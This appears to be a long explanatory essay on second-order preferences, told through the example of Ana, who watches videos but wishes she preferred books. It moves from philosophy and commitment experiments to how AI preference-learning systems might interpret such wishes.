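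Between a quarter and a third of the participants ranked the menus as Ana does in the table. They liked having no access best and compulsory reading least, with the choice in between. When they faced the choice, virtually all of them resisted, as they had expected to. They seem to have wanted to avoid the effort of resisting, not the risk of giving in, which supports Gul and Pesendorfer's idea that temptation makes people worse off even when they resist it. It also means that we can't tell how much people value a restriction only from how much it changes their behaviour.

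*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) studied a problem closer to Ana's. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Setting a limit was optional, but access to the app still cut the use of social media, browsers and video by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. In a separate part of the experiment, the researchers paid people for three weeks to use these apps less. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the payments and was still 19 minutes lower in the following three weeks, which suggests that the habit had weakened.

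Allcott and colleagues fit a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure depends on taking people's earlier plans as the standard and counting later use that goes against them as a problem. On the conflict reading, someone who has had a long day has a fair claim to some of that use. The limits are good evidence that people plan to use their phones less than they do, but we can't tell from them which description is right.

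### Contracts for going to the gym less

A more serious problem is that people may accept a commitment without wanting what it commits them to. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,248 gym members. In a typical offer, members could take $80 outright or receive it only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. The condition could only lose them money, so the obvious reason to accept it was to make themselves go. Many did, and the contracts increased their attendance.

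The researchers also offered contracts that paid members only if they went to the gym fewer than a set number of times. Hardly any gym members need help going less often, yet about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It's hard to believe that so many people switched between two conflicting preferences during one study, wanting each contract at a different moment.

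More likely, many of them were unsure what the contracts were worth and made mistakes, or accepted because they thought they should. A researcher's contract can look like a recommendation, and agreeing to a goal feels more virtuous than declining one. Accepting for either of those reasons is like saying what is expected, and it can cost money.

Two other results support the same conclusion. People who accepted contracts were hardly more likely than others to show signs of a self-control problem, or of believing they had one. When the researchers gave members information that made them more aware of such problems, demand for the contracts fell. If people had signed because they understood their own weakness, we'd expect more awareness to increase demand, unless it also convinced them they would fail and lose the money. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering the contracts made members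 worse off overall, even though they exercised more, and that a simple payment per visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently.

The earlier findings still stand. Toussaert's participants behaved as their menu rankings had implied, and in the Philippine savings study take-up was related to time preference, at least among women. But neither agreeing to a commitment nor changing one's behaviour proves what somebody wanted. Ana's friend could use the gym researchers' method by offering her a lock for the phone one day and a lock for the bookcase another. If she accepts both, she may only be being polite, and he should stop offering them.

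## Deciding how much authority the wish has

Suppose Ana's friend has asked his questions and made his offers, and it's clear that she prefers videos but would rather be someone who preferred books. She isn't being polite, and a guarantee of book evenings wouldn't satisfy her. After dinner she has to choose between videos and a book. Should her wish override her preference for videos?

On the outcome reading, this question hardly comes up. Ana already ranks book evenings above video evenings, so a friend who hides her phone is helping her satisfy a first-order preference. And if Pérez Carballo is right that a rational person must prefer the preferences she has, a fully rational Ana would never face the question. But plenty of real people seem to face it, and many philosophers have thought that the wish should take priority.

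### The case for giving the wish priority

An addict can want heroin more than anything else without valuing it. David Lewis thought that valuing something meant desiring to desire it, which would explain why the addict's craving doesn't count as valuing heroin. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1989) also proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he roughly meant after imagining it as fully as possible.

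On this account, Ana values reading even while she watches videos. But her wish does not show that a love of books is worth having. If she imagined in detail a whole winter of reading novels and no longer wanted to love books, her wish would be mistaken by Lewis's standard.

Peter Railton, another American philosopher, gave a similar account of well-being in 1986. He held that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk is hard to digest, so a fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

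Lonnie has never wished to crave water. Railton therefore gives authority to the wish a person would have if they knew more, whether or not they have it now. An actual wish is only evidence of that one. On Railton's view, Ana's remark should carry weight to the extent that she would still make it if she knew more.

Christine Korsgaard takes a more demanding position in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that because people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, the desire gives them no reason to act unless they endorse it. So if Ana doesn't endorse her desire for videos, it gives her no reason to watch them, and her wish doesn't have to outweigh it.

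This seems harsh on small pleasures, since few people have ever reflected on their liking for crisps. But reflection doesn't always favour the wish, and Ana could easily meet Korsgaard's standard. If she asked herself whether a tired person may spend an evening on videos and answered yes, she would have endorsed the desire, even if she still wished that she loved books.

### Objections from Watson and Bethel

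Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are simply desires. If Ana wants videos, wants books, and wants to prefer books, she has three desires, and we still need a reason to give the last one more authority. It may not be the strongest, or even the most thoughtful, since Frankfurt himself allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

Watson also asked whether someone could be like Frankfurt's wanton about their second-order desires, and not care which of them wins. Rostbøll's *Freedom as Satisfaction?* (2004) treats this challenge as one of the two main problems for Frankfurt's theory. For example, a man might pick up from a magazine the wish to love opera, but have no opinion about whether to keep that wish. It is hard to see why it should overrule his liking for pop songs.

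The other problem is a regress. If Ana's preference for videos needs a higher-order desire to give it authority, then her wish to prefer books presumably needs one too. She might want to keep that wish or be sick of it, but we can then ask what gives that attitude its authority. We need a reason to stop at the second level, and there may be no highest level to appeal to instead.

Senderowicz (2024), in *The first-person perspective and second-order desires*, argues that the levels can't multiply in this way. If people want to desire something, and want this for its own sake, they must be conscious of having this want. According to Senderowicz, they must then already have the deliberative first-order desire they wish for, and the two desires differ only in wording. That would stop the regress, but it would also leave the wish with no special authority, because Ana's wish to want books would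 just be her considered desire for books in different words. The view also fits poorly with someone who would love to love opera but is bored by every performance, because she seems to lack exactly what she wishes for.

In 1980, A. C. W. Bethel described a case in which someone should perhaps give up the wish to have different preferences. A man wants a Porsche and also wants to stop wanting things like Porsches. After thinking it over, he might conclude that he should get rid of the second desire because it is spoiling his fun. His considered judgement then goes against his higher-order desire, so the two can't be the same thing.

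A defender of the hierarchy could reply that the man now has a third-order desire, which outranks the others. But he is persuaded because the wish reduces his enjoyment and does nobody any good, not because the new desire ranks higher. If Ana has felt guilty about her evenings for ten years without opening a novel, she could reasonably reach the same conclusion about her wish.

### Frankfurt's later replies

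Frankfurt conceded that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being of a higher order. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he argued that a person can end the regress of higher-order desires by making a decision, and that this need not be arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum, which someone could do forever, but at some point they accept the answer without reservation because they expect every further check to confirm it. Similarly, a person can commit to a desire, believing that more reflection wouldn't change their mind, and that decision makes the desire fully their own.

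The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a sum has a right answer to check against, while it is unclear what Ana would confirm by re-examining her wish. If she confirms only that she still has it, a stubborn person's wishes will pass every time. If she confirms that loving books is worthwhile, then her wish gets its authority from being right about that, and her commitment adds little.

People can also make decisions they don't fully support, such as a New Year's resolution to become a reader. Frankfurt later relied on something less active than a decision. "The Faintest Passion" (1992) requires that the person be satisfied with the higher-order desire, which means having no interest in changing it. Because satisfaction is not another desire or judgement, it doesn't need a further one to support it. Someone whose higher-order desires conflict is ambivalent, and Frankfurt thought there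 was then no truth about what that person really wanted.

Rostbøll objects that a satisfied person looks much like a wanton, since neither has any interest in making changes. We also need to know how the person became satisfied. Ana might have no interest in revising her wish because she has thought hard about it, because she is exhausted, or because her family mocked anyone who questioned the value of books.

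Even so, a lack of satisfaction is informative. We can ask Ana whether she would give up the wish if she could do so painlessly. Bethel's Porsche lover would say yes, which is a good reason not to act on his wish. If Ana says no, her wish has passed one test, but we would still want to know why she wants to keep it.

### Values as distinct from desires

Watson proposed looking for authority in what a person values, which he distinguished from what moves them. A person's values are the considerations that lead them to judge one course of action best, and these can differ from their desires in kind, not only in level. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, illustrate the distinction with a frustrated parent who wants to treat her child fairly but sometimes also wants to scream. She has both desires, but it would be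 wrong to say she values screaming.

Watson also pointed out that people who are deciding what to do usually think about the options, not about their desires. The parent asks whether screaming would be fair to the child. If she decides it wouldn't be, she may well wish to lose the urge, but this wish results from her judgement and gets its authority from it.

So Ana's friend would learn more by asking her what is good about reading than by asking how much she wishes she liked it. She may answer that novels have taught her to understand people, which means she values what reading does, or that loving books is part of a good life, which means she values the love itself. If she can't think of anything good about reading, her wish deserves less weight, however strong it is.

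This proposal has difficulties too. In 1987, Watson acknowledged that people sometimes wholeheartedly embrace a course of action they don't judge best, perhaps because it is fun. A person's values can also be mistaken. Larry's upbringing has taught him to judge his attraction to Ted bad, so on Watson's distinction his wish to be straight reflects his values, although he might give up the wish if he stopped judging the attraction bad. Unlike a bare wish, an evaluative judgement gives us something to examine, but we may find that the judgement is wrong.

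### Bruckner's argument about Kara

Donald Bruckner argued in 2011 that philosophers had been examining the wrong decisions to find where second-order preferences have authority. His subject was instrumental rationality, which concerns how to pursue what one wants. He assumed that preferring X to Y gives a person a reason to pursue X, and asked what a second-order preference adds.

His example is Kara, who prefers to prefer spending money now to saving it. Perhaps she admires people who enjoy their money. Suppose she in fact prefers saving, and that saving her spare cash tonight is worth 8 to her while spending it is worth 5.

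One answer is that second-order preferences override first-order ones, a possibility the philosopher Alfred Mele raised. Under this rule, Kara should spend the cash. But spending it wouldn't make her prefer spending, so she would frustrate her preference for saving without satisfying her wish to have a different one.

A milder answer is that the second-order preference adds some force to the preference Kara would like to have. Suppose it adds 4 to the value of spending. Spending then scores 9, which beats 8, so again she should spend. Bruckner rejects this view as well. It is mistaken because the 4 points represent how much Kara would like to be moved by a love of spending, and reluctantly handing over her cash doesn't give her that.

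Bruckner concludes that second-order preferences matter in evaluating an action only when the action helps to change or keep a first-order preference. He recommends ranking them alongside the person's ordinary preferences, such as those for money, food and holidays.

The integration needs some care. If we treated "Kara prefers to prefer spending" as another way of saying that she prefers spending, she would prefer saving to spending and also spending to saving, which is a contradiction. Her having the preference has to appear in the ranking as a separate fact. With the 4 points attached to evenings on which a love of spending moves her, the ranking is:

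| What happens | Value to Kara |
|---|---|
| She spends because she prefers to | 9 |
| She saves because she prefers to | 8 |
| She spends although she would rather save | 5 |

She can't have the 9 tonight because she doesn't prefer spending, so she should save. But suppose some carefree friends invite her on a holiday, and going has a 50% chance of making her prefer spending the next 20 times she has spare cash. The change would be worth 1 point each time, so the holiday has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 20 × 1 = 10 points. She should go if the downsides add up to less than that. Her second-order preference is her only reason for going, though it gave her no reason to spend tonight. If she were already a happy spender, the same second-order preference would give her a reason to avoid company that might make her thrifty.

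This argument explains much of what seemed right on each side. Watson was right that the wish doesn't automatically win. Those who defended its priority were right that it differs from desires about how to spend the evening, because it is about which preferences to have.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because ordinary actions also change preferences. One version of Ana rates a video evening at 8, reading reluctantly at 3 and reading out of love at 9. Coming to love books would raise her average evening from 7.5 to 8.9, which would add up to 1,400 points if the love lasted for 1,000 evenings. Reading tonight instead of watching videos would give her 5 fewer points, so it makes sense if it raises her chance of coming to love books by more than 5/1,400, or about 1 in 280. Bruckner can accept this, since reading tonight would then be an action that helps to change her preferences.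 But the wish could then affect many evenings, provided that reading reluctantly does build a taste for it. If it only made her hate books, the wish would count in favour of watching videos.

His conclusion also fits some wishes better than others. Frankfurt's man at his desk already has a desire to work and wants it to be the one he acts on. If he acts on it this afternoon, he gets what he wanted without his preferences having to change first. Kara, by contrast, has no love of spending to act on. So before applying Bruckner's argument to Ana, we need to know whether she already has some desire to read that could move her tonight.

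Kara's wish may also seem weak only because she hasn't thought it through. Bruckner agrees that it doesn't carry much force. He distinguishes a mere second-order preference, like hers, from a fully reflective judgement about a first-order preference. Elsewhere he uses such judgements to defend some adaptive preferences, the kind shown by the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Bruckner considers a preference of this kind rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if they never reflect. So if Ana came to prefer videos because her job left her too tired to read, that preference might still be rational.

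### Whether following the wish is good for her

Bruckner's argument is about what it is rational to do, and it leaves open how much satisfying a wish benefits the person who has it. In Liu's psychological account, the conflict is between reflexive first-order preferences, which a person acts on without deliberating, and reflective second-order preferences, which take values and beliefs into account. Liu suggests that first-order preferences depend on fast, intuitive thinking and second-order preferences on slow, deliberate thinking.

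Liu argues that an impulse can outweigh a reflective preference, although someone who considers slow thinking more rational would expect the reflective preference to win. Liu's reason is that people often feel torn between following their heart and following their head, and may regard both as equally legitimate. Satisfying an impulse and living up to one's reflections each bring some utility, and people should do whichever brings more. Suppose that living up to her reflections by reading is worth 4 to Ana. After a hard day, satisfying her impulse to watch videos might be worth 5, so she should watch them. After an easy day, it might be worth only 2, so she should read.

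The rule is attractive because it lets the answer differ from one evening to the next. But it needs a common scale for the two kinds of utility, and we have seen how hard it is to find one on the conflict reading. It also works poorly when other people are involved. One of Liu's examples is a person who wants romantic affairs but, thinking of a faithful partner, wishes to want faithfulness instead. Whether this person should deceive the partner surely doesn't depend on how enjoyable the affair would be.

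Liu thinks that people should sometimes act on a second-order preference in an everyday choice. This conflicts with Bruckner's account less than it may seem to, because Liu's second-order preferences include the person's values. Acting on them is therefore much like acting on what Watson called values. Ana's reflective preference, in Liu's sense, includes her opinion of reading as well as her wish about herself.

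Another way to decide which desires count is to ignore their order. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) considers the theory that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Some philosophers would count only second-order desires, or only the desires people would have if they were better informed. Heathwood counts first-order and second-order desires alike, provided that the person is genuinely attracted to what they want and not merely disposed to try to get it.

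In one of Heathwood's cases, a smoker resolves to quit and craves cigarettes almost constantly for a month. At every moment he wants most to avoid smoking, and he does avoid it, but the month is miserable. If a brain aneurysm unrelated to smoking killed him at the end of it, he would have been better off smoking. Heathwood's explanation is that the smoker wanted to abstain only in the sense that he was set on it, while the cigarettes really appealed to him.

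Not every first-order desire passes this test. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he sees switched off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning on the radios does him no good. If Ana likewise picks up her phone hardly noticing and without any pleasure, she loses less when that desire is frustrated than she would if she looked forward to her videos all afternoon.

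The same test applies to her wish. She may delight in the thought of being absorbed in a novel, or she may only feel that she ought to be that sort of person. Heathwood's theory implies that getting her wish would benefit her directly only in the first case, though in the second it might still bring her benefits later.

A wish can deserve priority even if satisfying it is bad for the person. Heathwood describes someone who lets a friend have the last slice of pizza, craves it all evening, and would make the same choice again. Giving up the slice left this person worse off, but it was still the right thing to do. If somebody wishes to care less about pizza and more about friends, we shouldn't dismiss the wish just because their life would be slightly less enjoyable.

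### How observers decide which side is the real person

People who have to interpret someone else's wish rarely work through these theories. Instead, they form an impression of what the person is really like, and experiments suggest that this impression depends heavily on their own morals. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think behaviour reflects someone's true self when they consider that behaviour good.

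In one of their studies, some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for gay people but believed on reflection that homosexuality was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who had a strong desire to sleep with men but believed on reflection that this was wrong. Everyone then said whether the man's belief was part of his true self. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was and the condemning belief was not, and conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people gave priority to reflection, they would have said yes in both cases.

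An experiment by Newman and colleagues comes even closer to Ana's situation, because its character explicitly wishes to lose an urge. In one version, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but feels a pull towards equality. In both, he wishes he could stop feeling that pull. The 54 students rated several statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree), so lower numbers mean more agreement.

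| Statement about the unwanted urge | Urge towards equality | Urge towards discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Jim actually values what it draws him to | 4.41 | 6.63 |
| His true self draws him to it | 4.07 | 5.63 |
| His feelings draw him to it | 3.93 | 4.22 |
| His beliefs draw him to it | 6.33 | 6.59 |

The students understood the stories, since their ratings of Jim's feelings and beliefs hardly differed between the two versions. Jim's rejection of the urge was the same in both, but the students were much more willing to say that he valued its object when that object was equality. On Lewis's definition, he doesn't value the object in either version, because he doesn't want to want it.

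The same bias affects what people call weakness of will. In another of the experiments, an assassin either decides to quit and then kills for money after all, or decides to go on killing and then quits because he feels that it is wrong. He abandons his considered decision both times. On a scale where 9 meant strong agreement that he had shown weakness of will, participants gave an average of 5.73 when he killed and 2.74 when he quit. (Some of them read about a robber instead.)

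These findings have held up well. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original studies with 803 Americans. Participants read about people who had changed, for better or worse, in areas such as drinking, parenting and their treatment of ethnic minorities. On a scale up to 9, they rated how true each person was now being to the deepest part of themselves. Changes for the better averaged 6.81 and changes for the worse 5.23.

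Lee and Feldman also asked people to rate how much various political and moral changes came from a person's true self emerging. Liberals gave an average of 6.11 to changes in a liberal direction, such as becoming less sexist, and 4.89 to changes in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious. Conservatives gave an average of 5.57 to the liberal changes and 6.63 to the conservative ones. The original study had found a similar but much weaker pattern.

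In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas and colleagues (2018) found that people outside the United States, and even people with a low opinion of humanity, tend to believe that people are good deep down. This is only a tendency, though. Lee and Feldman had participants say whether a change came from someone's true self or from a more superficial one. On average, participants chose the true self for 2.72 out of four good changes and 2.14 out of four bad ones.

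Knobe describes a conflict in which neither side is morally good or bad. A student, Sandra, has a strong desire to study one subject but always concludes on reflection that she should study another. She stays up at night reading about the first and wishes she didn't want to. According to Knobe, most people think that the desire she rejects belongs more to her true self than the one she endorses. So when morality isn't at stake, observers seem to lean towards the urge, and if we took their reactions as our guide, Ana's friends would tell her to enjoy her videos.

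We don't have to accept those reactions. They are evidence of how people judge, and a philosopher who gives priority to reflection can say that people judge badly. *What I really really want* (2025), a philosophical article on nudging, maintains that some of our existing preferences have special status, that satisfying them is good for us, and that those who design nudges should try to find out what they are. But the liberals and conservatives who disagreed about the man's true self had read the same story. If there was a fact about his true self, at least one group must have been wrong, and neither could have discovered this by consulting its own sense of who he really was.

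### Judging someone else's wish

Knobe reverses the classic case of the unwilling addict to separate the wish from the observer's opinion of it. Most people think that a heroin addict's wish to stop craving the drug reflects the addict's true self. In the reversed case, Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because all her friends use it and she wants to fit in. Few people would say that this wish reflects her true self.

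Ana's friend can try the same reversal by imagining that Ana reads every evening and says, "I wish I preferred videos. Everybody at work talks about them and I feel left out." He is probably responding to her wish if he would recommend good channels as readily as he now recommends novels, and to his own love of books if he would tell her to be herself and keep reading. He could also describe her situation to someone who finds novels tedious and see whether that person agrees with him about what she really wants.

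Sometimes there is good reason to treat the two cases differently. A friend would be right to refuse to help Sandra overcome her aversion to heroin, but his reason should be that the drug might kill her, not that he has detected a true self that rejects it. Similarly, if Jim asks a counsellor to help him lose his pull towards racial equality, the counsellor can decline because discrimination is wrong. If the counsellor tells Jim that deep down he values equality, the counsellor may be describing only his own values, and Jim could reasonably answer that nobody would have said the same about an urge to discriminate.

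Observers can also see a wish where there isn't one. Newman and colleagues gave 161 people descriptions of someone who felt good almost every day and was highly satisfied with life. Participants' average agreement that the person was happy was 6.25 out of 7 when the person lived decently, but 5.21 when the person lived badly, for instance by neglecting old friends to chase celebrities. The analysis linked the drop to a belief that the person felt differently deep down. Even if Ana had never mentioned reading, a friend who disapproved of videos might have felt sure that she secretly wished for something better.

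## Putting the wish into a system that learns preferences

The app on Ana's phone has a record of nearly every evening she has spent with it, and perhaps one sentence she typed saying she wishes she preferred reading. What the app does with that sentence depends mostly on what its designers assumed about people.

Most preference learners assume that a person has one fixed utility function and usually picks what it rates highest. In the most common version, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, the chance that someone picks option c is proportional to

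exp(β × U(c))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best. Ana picks videos nine times as often as books, so β × (U(videos) − U(books)) must equal the natural logarithm of 9, which is about 2.2. For any positive β, the system concludes that she prefers videos and that her evenings with a book are slips.

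Her wish doesn't fit this picture, and designers can deal with it in several ways. They can treat it as noise and count it as one more choice of books. If the record has 270 video evenings and 30 book evenings, this moves the estimate from 2.20 to 2.16. They can assume that either the evenings or her stated wish must be a mistake. Or they can treat the wish as a second preference and average it in, which raises the old problem that doubling one set of utilities can reverse the answer.

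Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* explains why calling something a mistake doesn't help by itself. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which a machine learns someone's goals while helping them, assumes that the person knows their own utility function and tries to maximise it. Once that assumption fails, the machine could just as reasonably trust what people say as what they do. The post lists other behaviour that isn't "true preferences plus noise". People procrastinate when they would rather get on with their work, and the young don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Such errors are systematic, so another year of data would only make the app more confident that Ana's wish meant nothing.

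Designers still often assume fixed preferences. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that learns a user's preferences from conversation and stores them as rules, on the assumption that the preferences stay stable during use. That assumption is reasonable for choosing a drink to go with a sandwich. But a stored rule that Ana prefers books would be false, and a rule that she prefers videos would leave out her wish to prefer books.

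### Why more behaviour does not settle the matter

Even a complete record of what Ana would do in every possible situation wouldn't, on its own, let the app work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and contains all her biases. Together, R and p must produce the behaviour we observe. But for any R, some p will do this, because p can be a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is given.

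All of these explanations fit Ana equally well:

| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| Nothing at all | By habits that serve no aim |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible |
| Books more than videos | Well at breakfast, badly when tired |
| Videos more than books | Badly at breakfast, well when tired |

Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. In any reasonable programming language, the first three rows are close to the simplest possible. The last two are about equally simple, because reversing both what Ana wants and how she errs turns one into the other. We most need to tell these two apart, because they disagree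 about whether Ana's wish or her behavior in the evenings reflects what she wants.

They also argue, but don't prove, that any sensible account of a real person is much more complicated than the silly ones, because it would have to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

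The result still holds if the system listens to Ana as well as watching her, because speech is also behaviour, and some planner would make her say things she doesn't mean. The system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no observation could supply. One example is "People choose better when they are calm", which would let the system learn from Ana's record again. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational, but the experiments on the true self suggest that some of this agreement only reflects shared morals.

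### Building temptation into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value. The paper's solution is to build a specific bias into the model, which assumes that people discount a reward d units of time away by multiplying its value by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so preferences can reverse as a reward comes near.

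Suppose k is 1 and we count time in half-days. Videos give Ana 6 points in the evening. A book gives her 1 point in the evening and 9 the next morning, when she is rested and has something to think about. At breakfast, the evening is one half-day away and the next morning is two. Videos are then worth 6/2 = 3 and the book is worth 1/2 + 9/3 = 3.5, so she plans to read. In the evening, videos are worth 6 and the book is worth 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so she watches videos. Without discounting, the book is worth 10 and the videos 6.

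Evans and colleagues then infer a person's values from her choices. They calculate how likely many different combinations of utilities, beliefs and impatience would make the choices they observed. Their model includes two kinds of impatient people. A naive person doesn't foresee that her preferences will reverse, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and stops there instead. A sophisticated person with the same tastes foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

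In one test, a person ate at a donut shop twice and at a café once, after a detour. A model that didn't account for impatience inferred that the person preferred donuts. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. Both figures are only slightly above half, but the detour was enough to outweigh the count of meals.

This method can explain Ana's behavior in the evenings, but it has two limitations. Her utility function in the model covers only what happens to her, so the model can explain her wish only on the outcome reading. The method also treats the undiscounted values as her real preferences, which in effect favors what she wants at breakfast. On the conflict reading, what she wants when she is tired should also be considered.

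Later researchers have tried to rely less on a hand-picked list of biases. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) discuss a 2019 proposal to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it unless something limits which errors people can make. They favour a limit called resource rationality, the idea that many errors come from using limited time and attention sensibly. Habits, for example, save people the trouble of planning. A system that assumed this would give more weight to choices Ana had thought about for longer. That may well be right, but it is also a normative assumption.

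Ana's tastes might also look confused because she is still finding out what she likes. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a system that observes someone who chooses badly at first and improves with experience. They prove that some methods will recover the person's aim under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible under others. This kind of model suits someone who has hardly read a book since school, though it assumes that she has a fixed aim to discover.

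Other work tries to get more information from each choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. (It uses "second-order" to mean ranking preferences by strength, not wishing for different ones.) This could give the wrong result for Ana, who may open the video app quickly out of habit and choose a novel slowly because she cares which one it is.

### Updating on what Ana does

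A system can represent its uncertainty about what Ana means by assigning a probability to each reading and revising it as she acts. Suppose it starts with 0.4 for the outcome reading, 0.4 for the higher-order reading and 0.2 for mere talk. Ana then refuses a free phone lock and pays for a reading course. For each reading, the system estimates how likely she would be to do this if that reading were correct, and multiplies the estimate by the reading's starting probability. It then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

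| Reading | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Higher-order | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.74 |
| Mere talk | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The result depends mostly on the likelihoods, which come from a model of how a person with each kind of wish would choose, not from Ana's behaviour. We can build such a model from the utilities used so far. The next table shows how many points per evening Ana would gain over her present habits with each option, assuming that the course succeeds in changing her taste but that its fees and effort reduce her gain by 2 points per evening.

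| Option | Outcome reading | Higher-order reading | Mere talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading course | 1.2 | 6.2 | −3.6 |
| Free lock | 3.6 | 3.6 | −1.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose she chooses one of the three options according to the Boltzmann rule with β = 0.5. On the outcome reading, the course has a weight of exp(0.6) = 1.82, the lock exp(1.8) = 6.05 and doing neither exp(0) = 1, so the probability that she picks the course is 1.82/8.87, or about 0.21. The same calculation gives 0.76 on the higher-order reading and 0.11 for mere talk, which are close to the likelihoods in the first table.

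If β were 2, the same purchase would make the higher-order reading about 99% likely. If β were −0.5, so that Ana tended to pick what was worse for her, the probability would drop to about 6%. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore remains, because the answer depends on the β the designer chose.

Before Ana did anything, a restriction such as the lock had a higher expected value than helping her acquire a taste for books, at 2.5 points per evening against 2.2. With the new probabilities, helping her acquire the taste is worth 4.6 points and a restriction is worth 3.3. But there is still about a one in four chance that she doesn't have a higher-order wish, so it may be worth asking her a question first.

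The system could ask whether she'd still want to prefer reading if she was going to read every evening anyway and enjoy it. Suppose the chance of a yes is 0.1 on the outcome reading, 0.9 on the higher-order reading and 0.3 if she is only being polite. Then she will say yes with probability 0.7, and a yes will raise the probability of the higher-order reading to 0.95. A no will lower it to 0.25 and make a restriction the better choice, though the system would have to find one she minded less than the lock. Averaged over both answers, asking raises the expected points per evening from 4.6 to 5.0. That is about 10 more points a month for one question, so the system should ask.

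This calculation can only compare the meanings that somebody put into it. The table omits the conflict reading and the possibility that Ana signed up for the course to meet people, so no evidence could support either. The likelihood for mere talk may also be too low, given how many gym members accepted contracts both to exercise more and to exercise less. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the final probability of the higher-order reading from 0.74 to 0.64. A careful designer would therefore check the likelihoods against studies of real choices and reserve some probability for meanings nobody had thought of.

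### Armstrong's research agenda

In 2019, Armstrong set out a research agenda that tries to avoid the problem with behaviour by defining preferences as features of people's mental models. When someone thinks "I don't want to go down that alley, because I might get mugged", they compare two situations that differ in one respect and ignore almost everything else. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. It exists in the person's thinking whether or not they act on it. He acknowledges that treating such thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption that researchers would have to choose to make.

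The aim is to combine a person's partial preferences at about one time into a single utility function. Armstrong wanted a utility function because he expected it to be more stable than a tangle of conflicting preferences, and easier to apply in new situations. He sorts partial preferences into several categories:

- preferences about the world, such as wanting somebody to understand black holes
- identity preferences, such as wanting to understand black holes oneself
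- meta-preferences about either of these, such as wanting to be less biased
- meta-preferences about how to combine everything, such as wanting simple preferences to count for more

Each partial preference has a weight that reflects how strongly the person holds it. A program would group similar preferences, extend them to cases the person hadn't considered, put them on a common scale and add them up. Extending them is hard. Even Ana's preference for reading leaves open whether an audiobook counts. When one reader said they had no idea how to extend a preference for conscious happiness to every physical system that might be conscious, Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet do it.

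Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them. Suppose Ana's preference for videos has a weight of 5 and her preference for books has 3. If she strongly disapproves of liking videos, her meta-preference might halve that weight to 2.5, and books would win. Mild disapproval might lower it only to 4.5, and videos would still win. *Learning (meta-)preferences* had instead given higher-order preferences precedence over all lower ones, and had counted something as a bias only if the person would agree, at some level, that it was one.

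That earlier post also illustrates why the levels matter. Most people want their choices not to depend on options they reject. They would think it silly to order apple pie, hear that there is also cherry pie, and switch to blueberry. Yet a polite guest takes the second-largest slice of cake, a choice that depends on the larger slice they leave behind. This choice violates the meta-preference, but the guest approves of it because of a preference one level higher.

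Reweighting has a weakness with wishes like Ana's. It turns her wish to love books into extra weight on book evenings. Bruckner rejected this step in Kara's case because making Kara spend her money wouldn't make her enjoy spending it. Armstrong's identity preferences handle this better. The final utility function can depend on what the person is like as well as on what happens, so "I want to be someone who loves books" can enter it directly. He also suggests that we might combine identity preferences by something close to taking the lowest score, instead of adding. Scores of 9 and 1 would then be much worse than 5 and 5, even though their sums are equal, so a person couldn't make up for losing one part of who they are by gaining more of another.

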